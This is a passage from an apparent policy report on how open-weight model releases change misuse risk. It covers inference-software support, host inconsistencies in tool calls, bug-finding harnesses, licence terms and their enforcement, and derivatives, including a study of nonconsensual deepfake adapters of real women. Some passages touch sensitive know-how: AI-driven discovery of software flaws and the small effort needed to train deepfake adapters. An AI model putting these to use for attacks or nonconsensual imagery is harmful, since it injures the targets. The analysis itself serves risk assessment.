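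Finally, the user needs suitable settings. *Temperature*, for example, controls how random the choice of each token is. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. The company then enforced the right values on its own service, but it can't do that for people who run their own copies.

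### First-day support and a 66-day wait

Inkling had several unusual features, including its own way of keeping track of word order. People could still run it in llama.cpp, SGLang, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library on the day Thinking Machines released it, though Hugging Face notes that vLLM users needed a test build. A new design doesn't have to delay support if the engines' programmers can prepare for it before the release.

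DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash on 24 April 2026 (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). vLLM and SGLang supported them at launch, and LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced software for training them as well. According to Morishige's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 on a single DGX Spark with llama.cpp*, llama.cpp added core support only on 29 June, 66 days after the release, in 4,698 lines of code, and a correction to the chat template followed on 22 July.

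Much of the work was due to V4's design. The model compresses its record of earlier text, the KV cache, by a factor of four in some layers and 128 in others, and keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The vLLM project estimates that this cuts the cache for a million tokens from 84 GiB to under 10 GiB. But this design also requires the engine to manage several kinds of cache at once, which made V4 hard to support.

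People with enough skill didn't have to wait 66 days. By 13 May, Morishige was running V4-Flash on a desktop with DwarfStar 4, an engine another programmer had written for this one model. At the end of May, *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* described building a modified llama.cpp for a machine with an AMD processor.

llama.cpp took longer to support DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, which came out in December 2025. At the end of March, fairydreaming (2026), a volunteer who used AI to help find bugs in the new code, still had only a draft. llama.cpp's release notes list the finished support in a version from around the end of May, after V4 had come out.

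On 31 July DeepSeek published an improved V4-Flash, whose architecture llama.cpp already supported. Unsloth released compressed versions the same day, and Morishige had them running by the next day. A release that reuses an earlier model's design can therefore use most of the software written for that model. Software support also keeps improving after a model first runs. DwarfStar 4 ran about 25% faster on short texts in August than in May, although the weights had changed too. *DeepSeek V4 gets real*, a newsletter from June, called V4-Flash on vLLM "a better-supported test than it was a month ago".

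### The same weights on different hosts

Even after a model runs, its results can depend on who set it up. In November 2025 Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to companies that host its Kimi K2 models and to copies running directly on vLLM and SGLang. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the share of tool calls that followed the required format. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Host or engine | Kimi K2-0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
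|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 100 | 100 |
| DeepInfra | 100 | 86.9 |
| Chutes | 96.7 | 83.1 |
| vLLM | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| SGLang | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4 | 95.7 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

DeepInfra got every call right on one model and about one in eight wrong on the other, so a good set-up for one release doesn't guarantee a good one for the next. The format check also misses some faults. Nebius's copy of K2-0905 often failed to use a tool when it should have, making only 644 tool calls against 1,274 from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot competes with these hosts in selling access to Kimi, but it published the test and half of the requests, so others can repeat it.

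As with quantization, errors compound over a long task. If each call has a 76% chance of being valid, ten calls in a row will all be valid only 6% of the time. A harness that retries each failed call once would raise this to 55% if failures were independent, but a fault in the set-up tends to cause the same error again.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains where such faults come from. In a first attempt at Moonshot's test, K2-0905 on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The engine had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. Where an earlier message was empty, the template inserted a stray fragment of code. The parser also expected every call to carry an identifier like "functions.search:2" and threw away calls labelled "search:2". After Moonshot corrected the files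 published with the weights, the count rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks these by restricting which tokens the model may write, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

gpt-oss varied too. In August 2025 Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced Artificial Analysis's results for gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. Eight hosts had a median score of 93.3%, Google Vertex had 83.3% and Amazon 80%, even after some hosts had repaired their set-ups. That 13-point spread, from a single set of weights, is far wider than the gap of about two points that separates V4-Pro from GLM-5.2 on CAISI's general benchmarks. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, adds that a different host came top on each of three benchmarks,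 so no single host had the best set-up for everything.

### Iozzo's bug-finding experiment

A harness for finding software flaws passes on tool calls, divides up the work and discards false alarms, while the model supplies the reasoning. Cloudflare describes one in which some agents map the code, others each look for one class of attack, and a further set tries to disprove whatever they report.

The security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo measured how much this matters in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*. Iozzo tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 against Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7. Each model had to find crackaddr, a well-known flaw from the mail program Sendmail, in four versions of the code: the original source, a rewrite, a compiled program and a deliberately scrambled compiled program.

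Iozzo first ran the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. All the open models except GLM-5.1 did significantly worse than Opus. They recognised the original code but not the altered versions, where they took more steps to find the flaw. They were also less likely to write a small program to check whether an input triggered the flaw, and quicker to fall back on *fuzzing* (trying large numbers of generated inputs). Iozzo then used a harness built for the task, running each model ten times on each version, and this closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. It shares a base model with GLM-5, so its advantage over GLM-5 came from post-training.

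The experiment covers one flaw in a short piece of code, so it is weak evidence about searching a large program. A success rate measured over ten runs can also easily be off by 15 points. Factors other than the models may explain part of the original gap, since Claude Code is designed for Claude, and Iozzo ran four of the five open models through Together, the host with the lowest score for K2-0905 in Moonshot's test. That would still support Iozzo's main finding that the software around a model accounts for much of the difference.

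APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports a broader test by Niels Provos, who built a harness called IronCurtain. With the same workflow, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open GLM-5.1 all found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The model still has to be good enough to follow the workflow, which a small distilled model that Provos tried could not do.

### Improvements that also lift earlier models

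Cloudflare calls the harness "the bit that lasts" and advises building one that works with any model. If people do, a harness written for a second release will also improve the earlier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier model solves 20 of 100 tasks with an old harness and the second release solves 38 with a new one. If the earlier model solves 35 with the new harness, the new weights account for only three of the 18 extra successes. The other 15 come from the harness, which anyone could have published without releasing a model. A tester has to run both models with the new harness to separate the two effects.

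But a harness doesn't suit every model equally. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, while a public leaderboard that used a generic harness gave it 26%. The leaderboard's logs show that the model made 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the harness didn't have. OpenAI had trained the model with that tool but hadn't said which tools or harness produced the published score.

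Mavrin prompted the smaller gpt-oss-20b without offering it any tools, recorded which ones it tried to call, and then built those tools and a harness that used the model's own message format. With this setup, the model scored 60.4%, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. Mavrin knew of no earlier independent reproduction, although the model had been out for more than seven months. During that time, people who relied on generic software probably got much weaker performance than OpenAI had reported.

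A second release with a published harness could look far stronger than an earlier, equally capable model whose developer had kept its harness private. Developers still withhold harnesses. DeepSeek reported that July's update raised V4-Flash's score on the software engineering test DeepSWE from 7.3% to 54.4%, but Morishige points out that DeepSeek measured its coding scores with a harness it hadn't released.

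### What documentation adds

Good documentation can save a user from doing what Mavrin did. Hugging Face's guide to Inkling lists the memory and graphics cards that each version needs. It also gives commands for starting the model in each engine, scripts for running it across several servers, and a worked example of using it to teach a smaller model. Moonshot recommends settings for Kimi K2 Thinking in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

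Third parties write much of the most practical advice. Unsloth's guide to V4 explains how to install a desktop app, search for the model and download it. The app chooses the settings, can connect the model to coding agents, and lets users train without writing code. Unsloth also publishes its guides in a form that AI agents can search, so a user can ask a coding agent to do the set-up. Anyone can write such a guide at any time, so a well-documented second release has only a temporary advantage over a poorly documented earlier model.

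Published training methods can also be applied to other models. According to its notes on V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in different fields, then distilled them into a single model. Someone with enough computing power could try the same on an older base model. But such descriptions are less useful without the training data, which developers generally withhold, as Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* notes.

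### Who gains from better support

A novice who tries to run a model at home may give up after an error about an unknown architecture. Between April and June 2026, such a person could still use V4 through a hosting company, but without the privacy of a local copy. They could also run an older model that llama.cpp already supported. First-day support therefore matters most to someone who has little skill, wants privacy and needs an ability that the older local models lack.

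A skilled developer loses days or weeks when inference engines don't support a model, as the people who used DwarfStar 4 or a modified llama.cpp did. A professional team that can rent a server loses almost no time if vLLM or SGLang works at launch. The team may gain more from a good harness, because it has the expertise to judge which reported flaws are real.

How much this software matters also depends on the type of misuse. A fraudster who wants convincing messages needs a correct chat template but may never need a tool call. An agent that breaks into networks makes hundreds of tool calls, so the faults Moonshot found could make it fail. Better models may reduce the need for elaborate software. Forescout, a security company, reports that Opus 4.6 and the open Kimi K2.5 can find and exploit flaws without complex prompts, which it says puts them within reach of inexperienced attackers. However,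 the people who ran these tests were professionals, and they also used an agent framework with their own extensions to find four new flaws.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how much first-day support and a good guide help novices get a model working. Such a test would give novices two equally capable models, one with both kinds of help and one with neither, and count how many got each working on a harmless stand-in for a harmful task. There are also no figures on how many would-be attackers give up because they can't get a model to run. Published comparisons of hosts mainly cover mathematics, science questions and the format of tool calls, so the effect of a bad set-up on a real attack can only be inferred.

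The timing of software support is better documented, and it often favours the earlier model. By the time a second model is released, programmers have usually had months to fix the first one's template and parser, while the new one may still have faults like those that broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM. Better support for the second model adds to misuse risk mainly when the earlier model lacks it, as V3.2 did on llama.cpp for its first months, and only until someone writes the missing code.

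## More permissive licences

A model's licence determines what people may lawfully do with it. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have the same headline score, but any company may sell access to GLM-5.3, while most large cloud companies need a contract with Moonshot AI before they may sell access to Kimi K3.

### What the main licences allow

The MIT licence, whose wording Moonshot AI (2025) reused for Kimi K2, lets anyone copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 allows much the same and also covers the contributors' patents. Neither licence limits what people use the model for.

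Some developers start from MIT and add commercial conditions. Kimi K2's only extra condition was that very large products had to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 also covers "Model as a Service", which roughly means giving customers access to the model and letting them control the inputs or the training data. A company that does this needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that the threshold counts all their revenue, so a large cloud company that has only just begun to offer K3 needs an agreement, but a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models does not. Purely internal use is also exempt.

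Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) lets nearly everyone use the model for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for permission. Users must follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans many uses, including malware, fraud, weapons, military work and running critical infrastructure. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the model.

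For its M2.7 model, MiniMax (2026) combined a commercial restriction with a list of banned purposes. The terms of these licences compare as follows:

| Licence | Selling access | Selling a fine-tuned version | Banned purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Anyone | None listed |
| Kimi K3 | Large companies need an agreement | Same, if they also sell access to models | None listed, but use must be lawful |
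| Llama 4 | Anyone with up to 700 million monthly users | Same, but Meta's terms must go with it | A long list |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Only with written permission | Only with written permission | Five, including any military purpose |

### Towards permissive terms, and partly back

Chinese developers began with stricter terms. According to Huxiu, Z.ai allowed only non-commercial research with the first version of ChatGLM-6B and made companies register before using the next two generations commercially. It switched to the MIT licence with GLM-4.5. In 2023 Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for a Qwen licence, but it later released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 to attract developers. DeepSeek uses MIT for V4-Pro. Among American developers, OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Brodsky reports in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that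 Thinking Machines chose it for Inkling.

Some developers tightened their licences in 2026. MiniMax banned unauthorised commercial use of M2.7 in April, then relaxed its terms for M3 two months later. Businesses that earn up to $20 million a year from a product built on M3 need only display M3's name and notify MiniMax. K3's hosting clause followed in July. In August, Alibaba set a $50 million threshold for Qwen3.8-Max that applies to hosting companies and to makers of "AI work assistants", such as coding tools that compete with Alibaba's own. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba kept the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

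Licence terms depend mainly on how the developer makes money. TMTPost's *免费的代价* reports that Z.ai's own platform brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so Z.ai gains from any licence that gets more developers used to its models. Moonshot AI wants a share of what other hosts earn, and has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Restrictions can also have other causes, as when MiniMax excluded the United States from the licence for its video model H3 because Hollywood studios were suing it.

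These new conditions do little to prevent misuse. K3's licence lists no harmful purposes and requires only that use be lawful. A fraudster who runs K3 on a private server breaks the licence only by breaking the law, which they already intend to do.

### What a looser licence changes

Under the MIT licence, a hosting company can download a model and start charging customers for it the same day. With K3, a large company has to negotiate first. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still in talks in late August, a month after Moonshot AI published the weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. That is less true in China, where the largest independent host, SiliconFlow, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Despite the clause, more than ten outside companies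 offered K3 by September, many of them on their own hardware.

A looser licence also affects who can build a business on a modified model. A company can fine-tune an MIT-licensed model, sell the result under its own terms and keep the new weights secret. Anyone who distributes a fine-tuned Llama 4 has to pass on Meta's licence, including the use policy, so the restrictions also apply to the recipients. MiniMax requires permission for any commercial use of a modified M2.7.

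The third change concerns who may use a model as a teacher for distillation. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that Llama 3's terms banned using its outputs to improve any other large language model. From Llama 3.1 onwards, developers may do this if the new model's name begins with "Llama", according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The MIT licence has no such rule. A company that obeys licences therefore couldn't have used Llama 3 as a teacher but could use an equally good MIT-licensed model. Meta would have trouble catching a company that ignored the ban, since it can't see the outputs of copies that other people run.

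### How often people follow the terms

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. The researchers collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications that used the popular models. Automated analysis confirmed that 136,375 projects loaded a model rather than just mentioning one. The researchers then compared the licences at each step.

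Researchers judged that 17.5% of links from a dataset to a model broke the dataset's licence, and that 35.5% of links from a model to an application broke the model's licence. In 85% of the violations by applications, the model had a licence written specially for AI, such as Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept that type of licence.

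The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When the team used a European Commission compatibility table, which has no rules for the special AI licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Some of the violations may also not be real ones, because many applications contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. The user then gets the weights from a page that shows the original licence, and the application's author can arguably put any licence on their own code. The study is good evidence that application licences omit the models' restrictions, but the team didn't check what the applications were for, so it doesn't show how many people use models for banned purposes.

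*Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, traced 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but the special AI licences were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has one of these special licences, and 314 of the 321 applications with an identifiable licence had dropped it. Someone who builds on one of those 314 may never learn that StarCoder's terms ban certain uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that the restrictive Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL licences also tended to give way to looser ones when people made new models from old ones, even where this might breach the original terms.

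The best-known breach of a use restriction involved Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose terms prohibited military use. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had used it to build a military chatbot, ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they trained the chatbot on 100,000 records of military conversations, for use in intelligence work and operational decisions. In Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Meta calls the use unauthorised and the role of one outdated model "irrelevant".

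ChatBIT is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers' paper didn't specify exact military applications, but it is better evidence about licence enforcement. Meta knew who had breached its licence and where they worked, but had no practical way to stop them because they already had the weights and were in another country. If Llama 2 had come with an MIT licence, the only difference would have been that Meta couldn't call the use unauthorised.

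Less prominent breaches are even harder to find. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing how it handles reports of misuse.

### Effects on lawful adoption

Companies with lawyers probably take licences more seriously than the developers of most GitHub projects do. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) predicts that private companies will mostly comply with use restrictions because breaking them carries legal risk. There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of a licence on how many organisations adopt a model.

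When the developer of Terraform, ordinary software for managing cloud servers, tightened its licence, more than 140 companies moved within six weeks to OpenTofu, a version that other people maintained under open terms, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Users also complained about the terms of MiniMax's M2.7, and some thanked the company when it loosened them for M3. But many hosts accepted K3's conditions so they could offer one of the best open-weight models. A licence probably matters most when a similar model with better terms is available, as is usually the case when a second release matches an earlier model.

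### Hosts, derivatives and takedowns

A more permissive licence gives nothing directly to a criminal, who would ignore the licence anyway. In the simple model of who gains what, the criminal's best available score stays the same. Any effect on misuse would come through people who obey licences.

A more permissive licence may lead more companies to host the model, which could lower prices and give misusers a wider choice of careless hosts. The effect on price should be small. A host that pays Moonshot AI 30% of its K3 revenue would have to charge 43% more to keep the same amount, but Gundlach and colleagues found prices falling fast enough to erase that difference in two to three months. K3's clause also does little to keep the model away from careless hosts, because it exempts companies below $20 million, and small hosts probably have fewer staff watching for abuse than Microsoft or Amazon.

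A looser licence may also lead to more derivatives, including some that are useful for harm. The biology start-up in METR's footnote, which publishes its retrained weights, might respect a licence. M2.7's terms would require it to get permission for commercial work, giving MiniMax a chance to object, whereas the MIT licence would not. People who publish versions without safeguards are less likely to care about licence terms. Meta's policy bans removing safety measures, but the drift in licences on Hugging Face suggests that many uploaders pay little attention to such terms.

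If someone publishes a dangerous derivative, a restrictive licence gives the developer grounds to demand that a site remove it. Under MIT, the uploader has broken no term, so the developer has to rely on the site's own rules or on the law. Rights holders can win such demands, as in 2023, when a Danish group representing them forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books. But authors clearly own the copyright in their books, whereas it is uncertain whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that developers probably don't, and that in many cases they have no valid contract with the person they want to sue. If so, a developer that switches to MIT gives up legal claims that might have failed anyway.

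### Harmful but lawful uses

A looser licence could make the most difference to companies whose use of a model is harmful but legal. Surveillance software is lawful in many places, but licences such as StarCoder's forbid using the model for it, so a surveillance company that respects licences can't use such a model. An equally capable model under the MIT licence would give that company the full capability for the first time, even though headline scores would not improve.

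Defenders of use restrictions argue that the terms deter firms with a reputation and assets to lose, and give a developer grounds to end a customer's licence without waiting for a new law. A restriction can be worth having even if criminals ignore it, because lawful organisations can also cause harm, often on a larger scale.

A common objection to restrictive licences is that they burden almost entirely the people who comply. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage Burlington's power grid. Meta's policy forbids this, however careful the company is. The policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Read literally, its bans on writing malicious code and removing safeguards also apply to security testers and safety researchers. Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case, which helps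 people willing to ask and wait.

Both sides have a point, but the case for restrictions is weaker once a comparable permissive model exists. The surveillance company can switch to DeepSeek V4-Pro or GLM-5.3, and neither developer has reserved a right to object. The first strong model released under the MIT licence therefore removes most of the leverage other developers had through their use restrictions, and later ones remove little more. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* proposes that legislators, rather than developers, decide which uses to forbid. A law against a particular kind of surveillance would apply whichever model the company used.

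## Community adoption and ready-made derivatives

A permissive licence lets people build on a model, but most models attract almost no users. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 华尔街见闻's summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, reports that 85.6% of the site's nearly three million models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. A model in that small group soon has thousands of derivatives made by other people, some of which suit a misuser better than the original.

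### How a release gathers derivatives

Quantized copies usually come first, within days of a release. Fine-tuned versions take longer. So do *adapters*, the small additions that LoRA produces, which a user downloads separately and combines with the original weights. People also make *merges*, which combine existing models without further training. In the simplest kind, someone takes two fine-tuned versions of one base and averages them weight by weight:

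$$w = \lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda)\,w_2$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the values of the same weight in the two versions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the first version contributes. Merging a version tuned for medicine with one tuned for Japanese may give a model with some ability in both.

An adapter consists of corrections to particular weights, so it is of little use on a model with different weights. Averaging two models that share no ancestor generally produces nonsense. A second release with a new base therefore starts without add-ons, while the earlier model may have thousands. Some GLM-5.2 adapters might still work on GLM-5.3, however, because the two models share a base. User-written guides carry over more easily, since advice on choosing training examples applies to most models of the same kind.

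*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face from the parent models that uploaders named. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then fast, then levelled off. A derivative's description was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had automatically generated text in their descriptions.

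### Downloads and the shift to Qwen

The longest record of downloads comes from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Hugging Face gave them its complete weekly logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups began adapting image generators, and the share held by developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, mainly around Chinese developers. Among models uploaded in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads and Chinese developers as a whole for 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for American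 developers.

Hugging Face (2026) gives Chinese models a much larger share, 41% of the past year's downloads. Part of the gap probably comes from how downloads of converted copies are credited. Longpre and colleagues' rankings list groups that mainly convert other people's models as separate developers, and three of these groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Such groups make most of the conversions that let models run on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Qwen itself made only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses.

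*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only language models, tracking about 1,500 from the main developers. By its count, Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had nearly twice as many by March 2026 (942 million against 476 million). The shift was even larger among new fine-tuned versions and adapters, where Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These figures exclude repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads.

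Totals that include repackaged copies vary widely by source. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer of 2026, and the total was growing by 180 to 210 a day. At that rate there would have been about 175,000 by the end of November, which fits the figure of over 170,000 in 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000.

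Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion account for 1%. To adjust for size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's total downloads by the tenth-highest total among models of similar size at the same age. Thirty days after release, GLM-5 had 20 times that benchmark total. DeepSeek V3.2, also a very large open model, never reached the benchmark in the months they tracked, perhaps partly because llama.cpp couldn't run it. MiniMax M2.1 started at about four times the benchmark but was below it after 90 days.

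Good benchmark scores don't guarantee community adoption either. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discussed why Moonshot AI's October model had a mixed reception despite ranking near the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Two models with similar headline scores can therefore end up with very different collections of derivatives, and nobody can tell from the scores which will have more.

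### New activity or moved activity

If everyone who uses the second release has simply switched from the earlier model, its popularity adds little. Let $D$ be the earlier model's monthly downloads after the second release arrives, $D^*$ what they would have been without it, and $N$ the second release's downloads. The share of $N$ that moved from the earlier model is

$$\frac{D^*-D}{N}$$

Anyone can look up $D$ and $N$, but $D^*$ describes something that didn't happen, so it takes an assumption.

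How much of the growth in downloads of rival models came from Meta depends on how Meta's downloads would otherwise have changed. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a news site written by AI models, credits downloads of each derivative to the developer of the original. Monthly downloads of Meta-based models fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million in the year to September 2026, while the total for all the language models it tracks rose 2.8-fold. Meta's final share was 4.6%, which implies that monthly downloads of everyone else's models grew by about 580 million. If Meta's downloads would otherwise have stayed level, 9.9 million of that growth came from Meta, or less than 2%. If they would have grown as fast as the total, about 101 million came from Meta, or 17%. Most of the growth was new on either assumption.

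Downloads are a poor measure of use. Someone who keeps a copy of Llama on their own server doesn't need to download it again, while software may fetch a model thousands of times without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM's automatic tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses. They corrected for this by counting only downloads within a year of a model's upload, but that also leaves out people who still use an older model.

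Usage data show a different pattern. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand its monthly list of the ten most used open models. Meta's share of the tokens on that list fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, because none of its models was still in the top ten. OpenRouter customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so they do so quickly. People who have collected adapters for a model or fine-tuned it on their own data have more reason to keep using it.

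Records for individual accounts would settle much of this. Hugging Face can already recognise repeated downloads by the same user, so it could check how many people who download a second release had used the earlier model, whether they stop using the earlier one, and how many are new to models of that kind. Estimating $D^*$ also requires a comparison group of users who couldn't easily switch. llama.cpp users were such a group during the 66 days when it lacked support for DeepSeek V4. If they kept using older models at the old rate while vLLM users dropped them, the difference would measure displacement, though only roughly, because hobbyists and companies use models differently anyway.

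### From Stable Diffusion to Flux

Image generators offer a longer history of how users respond to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, and Stability AI released version 2 a month later. The company had filtered sexual images out of the new version's training data and replaced the component that reads prompts. Old prompts gave different results, add-ons made for 1.5 didn't work, and many users stayed with 1.5. SDXL, a larger version released in July 2023, gained a following. Version 3 Medium, released in June 2024, drew complaints about distorted bodies and about its licence. Two months later, Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released Flux.

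Flux was adopted quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that one version, FLUX.1-dev, already had more direct derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face, although its licence restricts commercial use. But Flux didn't replace the older models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face for Stable Diffusion 1.5, against 1.1 million for FLUX.1-dev. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also appear in Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, so people must have uploaded the 2022 model again. Together the copies accounted for 3.5% of downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1.

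Each release changed several things at once, so the separate effects of those changes can't be measured exactly. A restrictive licence evidently didn't stop people from adopting a model they thought was much better. When a new model wasn't clearly better, losing existing add-ons was a good reason not to switch. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 also needs less powerful hardware, since it has about a billion parameters and Flux has 12 billion.

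Version 2 is the closest of these to a comparable second release, and it added little because few people wanted it. Filtering its training data also did little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1.5. Flux was a clear improvement, so what followed its release reflects better quality as well as a new community.

### The trade in deepfake variants

Hawkins and colleagues studied one harmful result of this activity, image models that people had adapted to produce pictures of a specific real person. They began by collecting every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had uploaded 34,439 of these variants between November 2022 and December 2024, and other users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% were LoRA adapters. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer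 than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face to find out which base models people used.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants depicting a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Time since first release | 28 months | 5 months |

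About 96% of the variants that depicted a real person depicted a woman. None of the descriptions examined mentioned the person's consent. Both sites restrict sexual content, and few uploaders openly advertised it, but many hinted at it through tags. Some variants depicted adult film performers.

Making a variant took little data and computing time. Many descriptions mentioned as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

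Flux variants got nearly as many downloads in five months as Stable Diffusion variants had in more than two years. But the sample is probably biased towards Flux. The researchers found variants by looking for "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, and someone who adapted Stable Diffusion in 2023, when it was the usual choice, had little reason to mention it. The hand-labelled sample contains fewer than 1,900 deepfake variants from Civitai, a small fraction of the 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity".

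The monthly uploads are better evidence. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. If people had only moved from Stable Diffusion to Flux, the total would have stayed about the same. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux made such variants more accessible. But uploads had already been rising for nearly two years, and the researchers don't split the monthly totals by base model. They also don't report how many Flux variants depicted someone who already had a Stable Diffusion variant. Such a remake may look more convincing without exposing a new victim.

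### What a ready-made derivative saves

Only 2,804 people uploaded the 34,439 variants, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of them shared just one variant, while one user uploaded 975. Money can't have been the main motive, because tips totaled about $1,500, or four cents per variant.

In the simple model of who gains what, a published derivative counts as another release and raises the score of people who couldn't have made it themselves. Two base models with identical abilities can therefore pose different risks if only one has many harmful derivatives.

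A ready-made adapter can matter even if it saves each person only a little effort. Training one takes a suitable graphics card, some pictures and perhaps an evening to learn how, yet people downloaded ready-made adapters millions of times. Some downloads were repeats, and some people just wanted harmless pictures of a famous actor, but demand that high suggests that even a little effort deters some people.

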